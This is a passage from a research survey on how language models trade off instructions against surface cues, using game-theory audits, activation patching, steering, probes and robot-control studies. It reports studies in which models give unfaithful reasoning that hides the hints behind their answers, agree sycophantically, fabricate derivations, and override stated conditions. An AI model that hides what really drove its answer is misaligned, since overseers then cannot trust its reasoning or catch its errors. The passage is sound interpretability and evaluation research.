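| Llama 8B, Cooperate and Defect | 0.95 at layer 30 | 0.39 |
| Llama 70B, Cooperate and Defect | 0.97 at layer 77 of 80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 72B, Cooperate and Defect | 0.97 at layer 77 of 80 | 0.59 |
| Llama 8B, Circle and Square | 0.99 at layer 8, then falling | 0.15 |

In Llama 8B, the late surge appeared at all four steps that kept the usual action words and disappeared when Circle and Square replaced them. It was also absent from six of the random games. In those games, the shape of the curve depended on which label came first in the prompt, and the final answer mostly repeated the players' earlier moves. Without the familiar words, the model seems to have relied on other cues.

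The surge plausibly reflects the action words, but it doesn't predict how the models play. Llama 8B cooperated in 2% of rounds at the first step and in all of them at the fourth, while its final probability in the lens stayed between 0.36 and 0.39. This may be because the lens prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and lacked the chat formatting used in the real games.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also report that the final probabilities rank the three models in the same order as their behaviour with step-by-step reasoning, but their own figures contradict this. Llama 70B has the highest final probability of cooperating, yet with reasoning its distance from mutual defection was 0.00, so it practically always defected. At this point the paper treats that 0.00 as full cooperation, which is 2 on its scale. The lens results do match the direct answers in the named game, where the two large models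 cooperated and Llama 8B defected.

### Controlling the choice through one direction

The causal evidence comes from Llama 8B alone. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos extracted a steering direction from layer 22 by the usual method of subtracting averages. They then fixed the internal state's component along this direction at a chosen value, only at layer 22 and only at the last token of the prompt. As they raised the value from −30 to +30, the model's probability of cooperating rose at each of the 20 settings, from 0.00 to about 0.93, and its text stayed fluent.

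Ordinary steering, which added the direction at three layers and every token, also moved the choice both ways, but strong steering turned the text into gibberish. Switching off the five attention heads that attended most to the opponent's past moves changed the probability by only 0.04, so those heads don't account for the effect.

When the researchers extracted the direction again from three new sets of prompts, the new directions were nearly identical to one another but at right angles to the original. Fixing the component along the new direction barely worked, and the probability of cooperating was at most 0.51 at the highest setting. Their usual method therefore doesn't reliably find the direction that controls the choice, and it is unclear why the original direction controls it.

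The direction's meaning is also uncertain. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt the stag, but either can safely catch a hare alone. Adding the direction in this game pushed the model towards the hare, the less cooperative choice, so the direction probably does not just represent the word "Cooperate" or cooperation in general. The experiment shows that adding the direction can control the model's choice, but not that the action words normally affect the choice through it.

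The surge seems to come from general training on text. The base version of Llama 8B, which had no instruction tuning, showed a stronger surge and no correction at the end, although that comparison used an earlier and less controlled set of prompts.

### Audits of simulated games

Social scientists increasingly use language models in place of people in games like these, which has led to audits of how much the results depend on the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in how the prompt presents the same information from changes to the simulated situation. If changing only the presentation alters the outcome, the finding partly reflects the prompt rather than the situation.

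The follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), had copies of four models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 30 times per condition. Each player's prompt described it as a strategic agent that wants to maximise its payoff. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when this description was a paragraph and in 23.0% when it was a bulleted list with the same intended meaning. The table shows the largest difference, in percentage points, that each kind of change produced.

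| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game as moral, risky or neither | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Gemini's 9.0 and 13.8 and the two smallest figures could be due to chance. The actions were still called cooperating and defecting when the format of the description changed, so these familiar terms don't guarantee that GPT-5.2 will cooperate.

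Repeated play can magnify such effects because each defection enters the other player's history and can provoke another. The same change from prose to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when two copies of the model played each other, but by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed a fixed rule. To measure the effect of the cue itself, a tester can use first-round choices, as Ong did, or a fixed opponent.

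In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open models in five kinds of game. Changes of presentation made a significant difference in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changes of content in 56 of 111. One change of presentation, listing the two actions of the Prisoner's Dilemma in the opposite order, lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points and Llama 3.1's by 40.

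Even neutral labels can bias a model's choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models gave too much probability to an action called A, even when it was listed second. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its main experiment always used the labels A and B in that order, but doesn't determine how this affected the results.

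Bin Tareaf also changed payoffs so that the well-known strategy no longer earned the most points. In one version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation was the dominant action in every round. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Players of the ordinary game often defect at the end because nobody can retaliate afterwards, but in this version defecting only lost the model points.

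The ultimatum game gave a more precise test. One player offers a share of 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but people still often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so the best policy was to refuse anything less. Only one model, a small one trained to reason, did so consistently. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold matched the human habit instead of the new rule. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when rejecting would have given it 40. It ignored the payoffs but didn't follow the human pattern either. An average rejection rate would not have distinguished these two failures.

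### Evidence from newer models

No published study seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on all of these changes one by one. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou et al., 2026) comes close in design. It varies both payoffs and action labels in the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, and reports that models had limited sensitivity to incentives.

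Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play repeated games with random letters for the actions. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. The higher rates suggest that familiar words aren't all that keeps models from defecting. Some models evidently recognise the game's structure without those words, since Claude Opus 4.6 explained its choice of "Option J" by saying that it would cooperate. Affonso used neutral letters in every game, so the results don't show how much the usual words would have increased cooperation.

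*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on one-round dilemmas set in realistic stories, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Two copies of a model both cooperated in 47% of these. When 490 such games were presented as payoffs alone, without a story, the models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average. The stories also supply reasons to cooperate, such as the danger of accidental war, so this large shift isn't a clean test of whether models follow a superficial cue.

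In a smaller comparison from the same study, adding numerical payoffs to stories that already described the outcomes in words lowered the share of socially best choices by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over the Prisoner's Dilemma and a related game. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Numerical payoffs may therefore cue some models to play as game theory textbooks recommend.

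Inability is a less likely explanation for such shifts in recent models than in 2024 models. In a transcript from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini had to choose between actions labelled A0 and A1. It compared the payoffs for each possible move by the other player and correctly identified A1 as dominant.

A tester can run the missing test by combining the features instead of removing them in a fixed order. Each prompt includes or omits the game's name, uses familiar or neutral action words, and has standard or swapped payoffs, which makes eight prompts. Listing the actions in both orders makes 16, and collecting 50 first-round choices on each requires 800 short answers. The tester can then measure each feature's effect, with the others present or absent, by comparing prompts that differ only in that feature.

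Swapping the payoffs still leaves a dilemma in which either choice is defensible, so the tester also needs a game with one sensible answer. GPT-4o's garbled version of Ong's rules is such a game. If both players defect, each serves 1 year, and if both cooperate, each serves 3. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves 5. Defecting is therefore better for each player and for the two together. A model that chooses the better action when the actions are called X and Y, but cooperates when they have their usual names, is following the word "cooperate".

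## Locating the instruction and the cue inside the model

If a label or a name changes the answer in a behavioural test, the model may have failed to encode the instruction, encoded it without using it, or used it but been influenced more by the cue. Researchers distinguish these cases by examining the model's internal values. This requires access to its weights, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

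### Represented, attended to, decisive

A tester can ask three questions about the instruction, in order of how much a "yes" would prove:

| Question | Method | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model represent it? | Train a probe to read from the internal state which instruction the prompt contained | Whether later layers use the information |
| Does the model attend to it? | Measure the attention weight on the instruction's tokens | Whether the copied information affects the answer |
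| Does it cause the answer? | Replace the relevant internal values and see whether the answer changes | Whether the same holds for other prompts, and whether the model normally works this way |

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports the weaker kind of probe result. A probe on one of the model's internal representations easily decoded how decisively the model favoured an action, but editing that representation did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

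Attention measurements are incomplete for a different reason. Each layer's attention consists of several parallel heads. As Zhang and colleagues explain, one part of a head determines which tokens it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. Attention weights show only the first part. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared heads in Gemma-3, an open model from Google, when a user disputes a correct answer. The 32 heads that best predicted whether the model would give in attended mostly to the later part of the dialogue, where the user disagrees. This suggests that the user's influence passes through these heads but doesn't confirm it.

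Interventions can also mislead. In Llama 8B, a steering direction controlled cooperation, but this did not prove that the action words normally affect cooperation through that direction.

### Where a model stores the task

A model could work out what an instruction asks for as soon as it has read the instruction, or only while it processes the question. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, before instruction training and after each of two stages of it. Four of the eight tasks formed two pairs, and the tasks in each pair used the same questions. In one pair, the first instruction asks for the comparative form of an adjective and the second asks for its antonym, so the answer to "cold" should be "colder" for the first and "hot" for the second.

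They patched the model as follows:

1. Run the full prompt and save the internal state at the last token of the instruction, usually a full stop, at every layer.
2. Run the question without the instruction, with a meaningless filler token in front.
3. Replace the filler's state with the saved one, at one layer or several, and see how far the right answer rises among the model's candidates for the next word.

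The saved state helped, most strongly at particular layers. Because it comes from a point before the question, the model must already have formed a usable summary of the task by then. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these summaries instruction vectors.

The layers worked much better together than alone. In the task of saying whether an animal can fly, patching layers 3 and 7 of the 1-billion-parameter models, or layers 3 and 4, helped far more than patching either layer of the pair. If $f$ is the improvement from a patch, then

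$$f(\text{layers } i \text{ and } j) \geq f(\text{layer } i) + f(\text{layer } j).$$

Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity and found it in every model and task.

Their main measure, the reciprocal of the answer's rank, would produce some superadditivity by itself because it changes little until the answer is near the top. Suppose each patch alone moves the answer from 50th place to 10th, and both together move it to 1st. The measure then rises by 0.08 for each patch alone and by 0.98 for both, even if the patches' effects on the underlying scores simply add up. The researchers saw the same pattern in those scores (logits, which the model converts into probabilities), so the measure doesn't fully explain the superadditivity.

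Using 200 rewordings of each instruction, a linear probe trained on the vectors identified the task with over 98% accuracy. Probing also worked on models without instruction training, so high probe accuracy doesn't show that a model will follow the instruction.

### Why testing one component at a time can fail

Most searches for the parts of a model that matter change one part at a time and add up the effects. Suppose the right answer appears only if components A and B both carry the instruction. Inserting either one alone into a run without the instruction has no effect, so the search rules out both. Removing either one from a run with the instruction eliminates the right answer, so each seems responsible for the whole effect.

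If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, inserting one restores the answer completely, but removing one has no effect because the other takes over. A tester should therefore patch in both directions and also patch groups of components together.

### Do instruction vectors select a circuit?

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues propose that the early layers use much the same components to build the instruction vector for every task, and that the vector then determines which later components process the question.

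To avoid the problem with one-at-a-time patching, they traced how information flows through the model without changing anything. They treated each step of the model as linear for one specific input. They followed paths from each token to the output, keeping only the connection each head attended to most, and counted the paths that put the right answer among the top 100 candidates.

The last token of the instruction usually had the most such paths. The exception was the flying task, whose instruction has a first sentence describing the decision and a second specifying "yes" or "no" as the output. There, the full stop after the first sentence had the most paths, which fits the idea that the model summarises a task as soon as its description is complete. The paths for different tasks used nearly the same heads in the early layers but different heads in later layers.

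This is weaker evidence than the patching because it doesn't show that changing the vector would switch the later heads, and the tracing covered only the 1-billion-parameter models. The paper's similarity scores (0.81 to 0.91 for the first two layers and 0.24 to 0.48 for the last two) compare two settings of the tracing method on the same task, so they don't measure differences between tasks. The comparison between tasks relies on looking at maps of head activity. A direct test would be to insert the antonym vector into a run that asks for comparatives and check whether the later heads change accordingly.

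### Heads that carry a cue to the answer

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, did a similar search for cues. Their multiple-choice prompts contained one of four cues to a wrong option: a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, or a worked example in which the same question has the wrong label. They collected flips, which are questions where a model answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option with it.

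For each flip, they replaced the output of one head at the last token of the prompt with its output from the run without the cue. They did this for every head in a band of middle layers and ranked the heads by how many flips they reversed. They then patched the best heads together on other flips:

| Model | Flips reversed by the best 8 heads | By the best 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
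| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of the flips. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test flips were also used to choose the heads. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, seven heads reversed 80% of the flips caused by a user's suggestion.

The four cues share much of this route. In the two models Gupta and colleagues tested, heads chosen using only three kinds of cue still reversed 60% to 98% of the flips caused by the fourth. Instruction training doesn't seem to have produced these heads, since copying two sets of their weights from the base version into an instruction-trained model left its rate of cue following at about 80%. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports that the same heads still carry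 most of the remaining errors after training against cues.

However, switching off the single best head usually had no more effect than switching off a random one, so a search that removed heads one at a time would have missed most of this.

### Readers and writers

Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader if it attends most to the letter of the cued option, and a writer if it mostly attends elsewhere but patching it reverses many flips. The evidence only partly supports the idea, implied by these names, that readers pick up the cue and pass it to writers. In the three larger models with clear readers, most of the readers had almost no effect when patched alone.

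The researchers tested the connection between the early readers and the writers only in Gemma-2-2B. Patching three early readers reversed 17 of 76 flips. The same patch reversed only 1 when they held the writers at their values from the cued run, so the readers' effect passes through the writers. But patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 flips normally and 3 with the writers held fixed, so the writers pass on other heads' effects too.

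A reader's attention to the cued letter also results partly from the answer the model is forming. The letter appears in the list of options even when the prompt has no cue. On such prompts, the readers in two other models attended most to that letter in 22% to 47% of the items where the model was about to choose it, and in 4% of the items it answered correctly. Gupta and colleagues therefore base their causal claims on interventions.

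Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used a control to separate carrying a cue from producing an answer. They added a user's mistaken opinion to a question, which changed the model's answer from, say, D to B. In a second version, they left out the opinion and swapped the letters of the two options, so that B became correct. The model's answer changes in both versions, but only the first contains a cue.

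In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the last token's state with its state from the original question began to undo the opinion's effect at about layer 12. In the swapped version, the replacement had almost no effect before layer 17. So the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer. The logit lens showed no sign of the opinion at that stage.

Some early heads mattered only when there was an opinion. The heads that mattered from layer 17 onwards did so in both versions, and they seem to output whichever answer the model gives. The main writer head that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama is in layer 17, so it may be one of these general answer heads.

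The two studies also differ on how much the heads matter outside multiple choice. With open trivia questions, the heads identified by Gupta and colleagues reversed only 16% of flips in Gemma-2-2B and 7% in Llama. Chen and colleagues found that 8 of their 10 most influential early heads in Llama were the same for trivia as for multiple choice. But they measured how much single heads shifted the scores, and a head can shift a score without changing the answer.

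### Present in the model but outweighed

The instruction is easier to separate from the rest of the input in models that control robots. The camera image can stay the same while the instruction changes from "pick up the red cup" to "pick up the green cup", so any difference inside the model must come from the words.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that a linear probe could identify the instructed object in robot-control models, although the instruction's tokens contributed little to the robot's movement. Perhaps the later layers cannot use the information in that form. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that these layers do use it, but that a bias learned in training outweighs it.

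They studied world action models, which predict future video along with the robot's movements. One of these, OpenWAM, succeeded on 11% of instructions in new scenes, and on 48% after further training on scenes in which the same view came with different instructions. They then trained probes to tell whether each part of the image belonged to the instructed object or to another one. Averaged over 270 places in the model, the probes scored 51.5% before the extra training and 77.5% after it. If the model ignored the instruction, the probes would score 50%, so on average the original model represented the target very faintly.

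To isolate that faint signal, Ji and colleagues gave the model pairs of instructions for the same image. B is the object the robot habitually picks, and A is the alternative. $\Delta_A$ is the internal state for object A minus the state for object B when the instruction names A, and $\Delta_B$ is the same difference when it names B. Half the gap between the two is called $I$, and their average is called $U$. $I$ captures the instruction's effect, because anything that stays the same under both instructions cancels out. $U$ contains the habit, along with ordinary visual differences between the objects. At layer 8 of OpenWAM, the average $I$ had a length of 3.4 and the average $U$ had a length of 26.1.

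The researchers then added 32 times $I$ to the parts of the image that showed the instructed object. Without any training, the success rate on 132 scenes rose from 4% to 53%. The later layers evidently respond to this signal when it is strong enough. It is less certain whether the signal was already competing with the habit at its normal strength, because the researchers added it only to the object they knew to be right. Adding a random vector of the same length to the same object would show how much of the gain comes from marking the object with any vector.

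A training experiment supports their account. Ji and colleagues trained OpenWAM to make the instructed object easier for a linear probe to read, without showing it any movements for the new instructions. The model's success rate on the full benchmark rose from 5% to 65%. At layer 8, $I$ grew fourfold and kept nearly the same direction, while $U$ shrank by 12%.

### Attention and internal change as measures

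Ji and colleagues also measured how much the image tokens attended to the words that distinguished the instructions. Across 48 combinations of model and instruction, the correlation between this attention and success was −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.21. The longest-trained instruction-following version gave those words about 21% less attention than the original, though training for readability in a different set of scenes raised attention to them by 17%. Total attention is therefore a poor measure of whether a model follows the instruction.

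Changing the model's attention was more informative than measuring its total amount. In a small test on another robot model, Motus, the researchers used text from a different instruction to determine where the model attended, without changing the content that attention copied from the original text. The predicted behaviour switched to match the other instruction in 28 of 36 cases. When they changed only the copied content, the behaviour never switched. The instruction therefore worked by redirecting attention, which a measure of the total can miss.

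The size of an internal change can also be a misleading guide to its effect on behavior. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, by changing words in their instructions to synonyms, more general words, opposite directions, or objects that weren't in the scene, and by removing the instruction entirely. In GR00T, reversing a direction such as "left" changed the internal states comparatively little but had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement. Naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one, which suggests that the model relied mostly on the scene to identify the object.

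These effects show that the words influence the movement, but not that the model understands them. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the movement recorded for the original instruction, even when the instruction had changed. If the recorded movement was to the left and the new instruction was to go right, a robot that correctly went right and one that was merely confused by the new wording would both depart from the recording.

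Their study also shows the risk of a common approximation. To save time, researchers often estimate the effect of a patch from a gradient, which measures how a small change in an internal value would affect the result:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{altered}}) \cdot \nabla_a M,$$

where $a$ is the internal value and $M$ the measure of the output. In GR00T, these estimates closely matched real patching, with a correlation of 0.95. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.09, and for reversed directions the two methods disagreed even about the sign of the effect. A tester who uses the estimate should check it against real patches on the same model.

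### A patching protocol for one conflict item

A tester can adapt the rice example for patching. The prompt starts with the instruction to choose the lowest price per kilogram, then lists the four bags, and ends where the answer begins. Bag B is again the right answer, bag C has the "best value" label, and bag D costs the most per kilogram. The results below are invented.

1. **Run the item with and without the cue.** The version without the cue has "new packaging" on bag C, or another neutral label with the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up. Suppose the model answers C with the cue and B without it. Then change "lowest" to "highest" in the neutral version. If the model now answers D, it can act on either instruction.

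2. **Patch the cue positions.** Copy the internal states of the label's tokens from the neutral run into the conflict run, one block of layers at a time. Let $s$ be the logit of B minus the logit of C. The share of the cue's effect that the patch removes is

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{conflict}}}{s_{\text{neutral}} - s_{\text{conflict}}}.$$

If $s$ is −2 in the conflict run, 3 in the neutral run and 2 after the patch, $R$ is 4/5, or 0.8.

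3. **Patch the instruction positions.** Copy the states of the instruction's tokens, including its final full stop, from the "highest" run. The neutral "lowest" run would be useless as a source here. Tokens draw only on earlier tokens, so the instruction's states are the same whichever label comes later. Measure how far the patch raises D relative to B, first in the neutral run and then in the conflict run. If the shift is 6 in the neutral run and 5.5 in the conflict run, the instruction still has nearly its full influence and the cue is outweighing it. If the shift falls to 1, the cue is preventing the instruction from having much effect.

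4. **Compare with random components.** Patch the same number of other tokens in the same layers. For the cue patch, these must come after the label, because earlier tokens have identical states in both runs and patching them would do nothing. If the tester goes on to patch individual heads, the comparison is with random heads from the same layers.

Patching the input to the first layer is the same as editing the text, so a success there adds nothing to a behavioural test. Patches at later layers show how long the answer continues to depend on those positions. If a patch stops working at some depth, the information has probably already moved to other tokens. The tester should therefore use other items to find a block of layers where each patch works, and then read the result for this item:

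| Cue patch | Instruction patch | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Large effect | Both influence the answer, and their relative strength decides it | Strengthen the instruction's signal and see whether the answer changes |
| Large effect | Little effect | The cue controls the answer | Use a probe to see whether later tokens still carry the instruction |
| Little effect | Large effect | The instruction controls the answer | Try a stronger cue |
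| Little effect | Little effect | Another cue controls the answer, or the information is elsewhere | Patch more positions and layers together, and reorder the options |

The last row is the easiest to misread, because it would result either from a model that always picks the third option or from one that has already copied the instruction into the descriptions of the bags before the patched layers.

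## What the model's written reasoning reveals about the cue it used

Patching requires access to a model's weights, but a tester can often read the steps a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. This text can serve as a record of what determined the answer, and writing it can also change the answer. Testers need to check these two roles separately, because a trace may lead the model to its answer without mentioning the cue that influenced it.

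### Whether models mention the cues they use

In the usual test, the model answers a question with and without a cue that points to a wrong option. The tester keeps the cases where the model switches to that option and counts how many of the reasoning traces mention the cue.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known early experiment from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

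In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

Reasoning models often fail to mention a cue that changed their answer, but ordinary models mention it even less. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. One question asked about the temple-mound builders, who were Mississippian, and the professor chose Hohokam. One trace concluded that Mississippian fitted best but that the professor's choice deserved respect. Another simply asserted that the Hohokam had built the mounds. When DeepSeek-R1 switched to the professor's answer, it described his influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek model.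 When the cue was a black square next to an option, R1's rate was 25%. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", almost no trace from any model described the question's influence.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions. A judge model found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of 10,276 switches, with large differences between hints:

| Hint pointing to a wrong answer | Traces that acknowledged it |
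|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests the rate was higher because the hints were more explicit, the judge's standard was broader and the model may have changed. The judging method alone can change the rate substantially. A second method, which began with a keyword search, gave Qwen3.5-27B a rate of 98.9% instead of 68.3%, so rates from different studies are not comparable.

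A tester should read the reasoning trace as well as the explanation in the final answer. By a rough keyword count, 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a final answer may omit the hint simply because it is short. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that in 11.8% of the cases where models followed a hint, neither the trace nor the final answer mentioned it.

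*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that their explanations still omitted some factors that substantially changed their decisions.

### What a missing mention is worth

A trace that omits the cue may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. When they substituted three dots for traces that omitted the hint, the answers of three small models changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so those traces had affected the answers.

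They also sampled many traces per question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. Extra samples hardly helped with hints in metadata or black squares. The 90% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach 89% with 16 independent tries:

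$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

Some reasoning that omits the cue is also accurate, because the cue didn't cause the switch. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time in job, loan and university applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision flipped. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other.

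The published effect and p-value imply roughly 350 flips among 2,500 pairs, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If religion only ever helped these applicants, it caused about 90 of the flips, and the rest were noise. A model that cited religion exactly when it caused the flip would have cited it in about a quarter of them. The 12.4% still suggests omissions, but far fewer than it first seems to.

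Arcuschin and colleagues don't count a reasoning trace as citing an attribute if it only repeats the attribute from the application. Testers should apply the same rule to cues, since a model can copy a label without relying on it.

Suppose a model mentions a cue in 25% of the cases where it used the cue and in 5% of those where it didn't. A mention then multiplies the odds that it used the cue by 5. The absence of a mention multiplies those odds by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.8, so it is very weak evidence that the model didn't use the cue.

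A model can write out a detailed derivation and still rely on a cue. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation with an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4. An analysis of the model's internals indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint to get the 0.8.

### Self-reports that change with a label

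A tester could instead ask a model to report on itself as it works. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when only the wording around a task changes. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each action, they rated their own strain from 1 to 7.

The models could also use a tool described as clearing internal caches and resetting the system to a neutral processing state. The tool had no effect on the task. In the control runs, they had a tool for checking the system's status instead. Another condition added a prompt instruction to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. The table shows the average change in the rating between using the tool and the next action.

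| Model | Status tool | Reset tool | Reset tool, told to ignore its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.08 | −0.38 | −0.48 (too few uses to judge) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.00 | −1.48 | Never used the tool |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.30 | −1.52 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −0.57 | −1.38 | −1.12 |

All four models reported less strain after using the reset tool, although none ever completed the task. The tool's description was enough to produce the drop, even when the tool returned a neutral message. Gemini's and Grok's reports still shifted when the models were told to ignore the label.

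The last condition is the most informative because its extra instruction tied the ratings to the submissions, so the reset gave no reason to lower them. Without that instruction, a model could reasonably believe the description and report that its state had been reset. Szeider compares this to a placebo, which can make a patient's report of less pain accurate. The result for Grok is weaker than it looks, because its ratings also fell after the status tool, and the difference between −0.57 and −1.12 could be chance. Szeider did not test the status tool with the extra instruction. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about how models explain their answers, because it concerns reports of a state.

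### Reasoning that replaces the stated condition

Models usually reason before answering because it improves the answer, but it can also lead them away from the instruction. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningTrap, a test set of 84 altered competition mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles based on ten classics. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model took them to be only temporarily infertile and calculated the growing population of the original problem. Another prompt included a statement that the problem was not Tower of Hanoi, which a model treated as a typing error.

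The scores on the altered puzzles were:

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% |

Each of the first four rows compares one model in two modes, and the last two compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model built from it. All of these models are now old. The score dropped a lot for three of the four models with two modes but didn't change for Gemini, so reasoning does not have this effect in every model.

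Most failures didn't come from overlooking the condition. A judge model checked whether the first 15 paragraphs of each trace reflected the puzzle's conditions. With reasoning on, 96% of Qwen3-32B's traces passed. Of those, 38% ended in the right answer, compared with 37% of all traces, so passing was almost no evidence that the model would act on the condition. Only about 9% of the few traces that failed the check ended in the right answer. The check was lenient, because a trace could pass if part of it resembled any step of the reference solution.

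Jang and colleagues also tested whether models mistook the changes for typos. They told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions as written. On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, three versions of this hint raised the model's score from 30% to between 36% and 43%, so most of the errors remained.

The mathematics results are less reliable than the puzzle results because the answer key contains mistakes. One published item asks for the solutions of

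$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2,$$

and the key gives 3 and −1, but at −1 the left side divides by zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest value of an expression that can equal 1/84. A model that reasoned correctly would lose marks on both.

### When reasoning helps

In other tests, reasoning made models more reliable. For example, it made GPT-5.4 much more consistent across equivalent questions about a queue. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had models solve atmospheric science problems by writing and running code. Models often had the right formula but failed to apply the problem's constraints consistently over several steps, and stronger reasoning models made fewer of these errors. But even strong models often used a standard method when the problem's conditions ruled it out. *Reasoning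 or Rambling?* (2025) found that models were harder to persuade with reasoning on.

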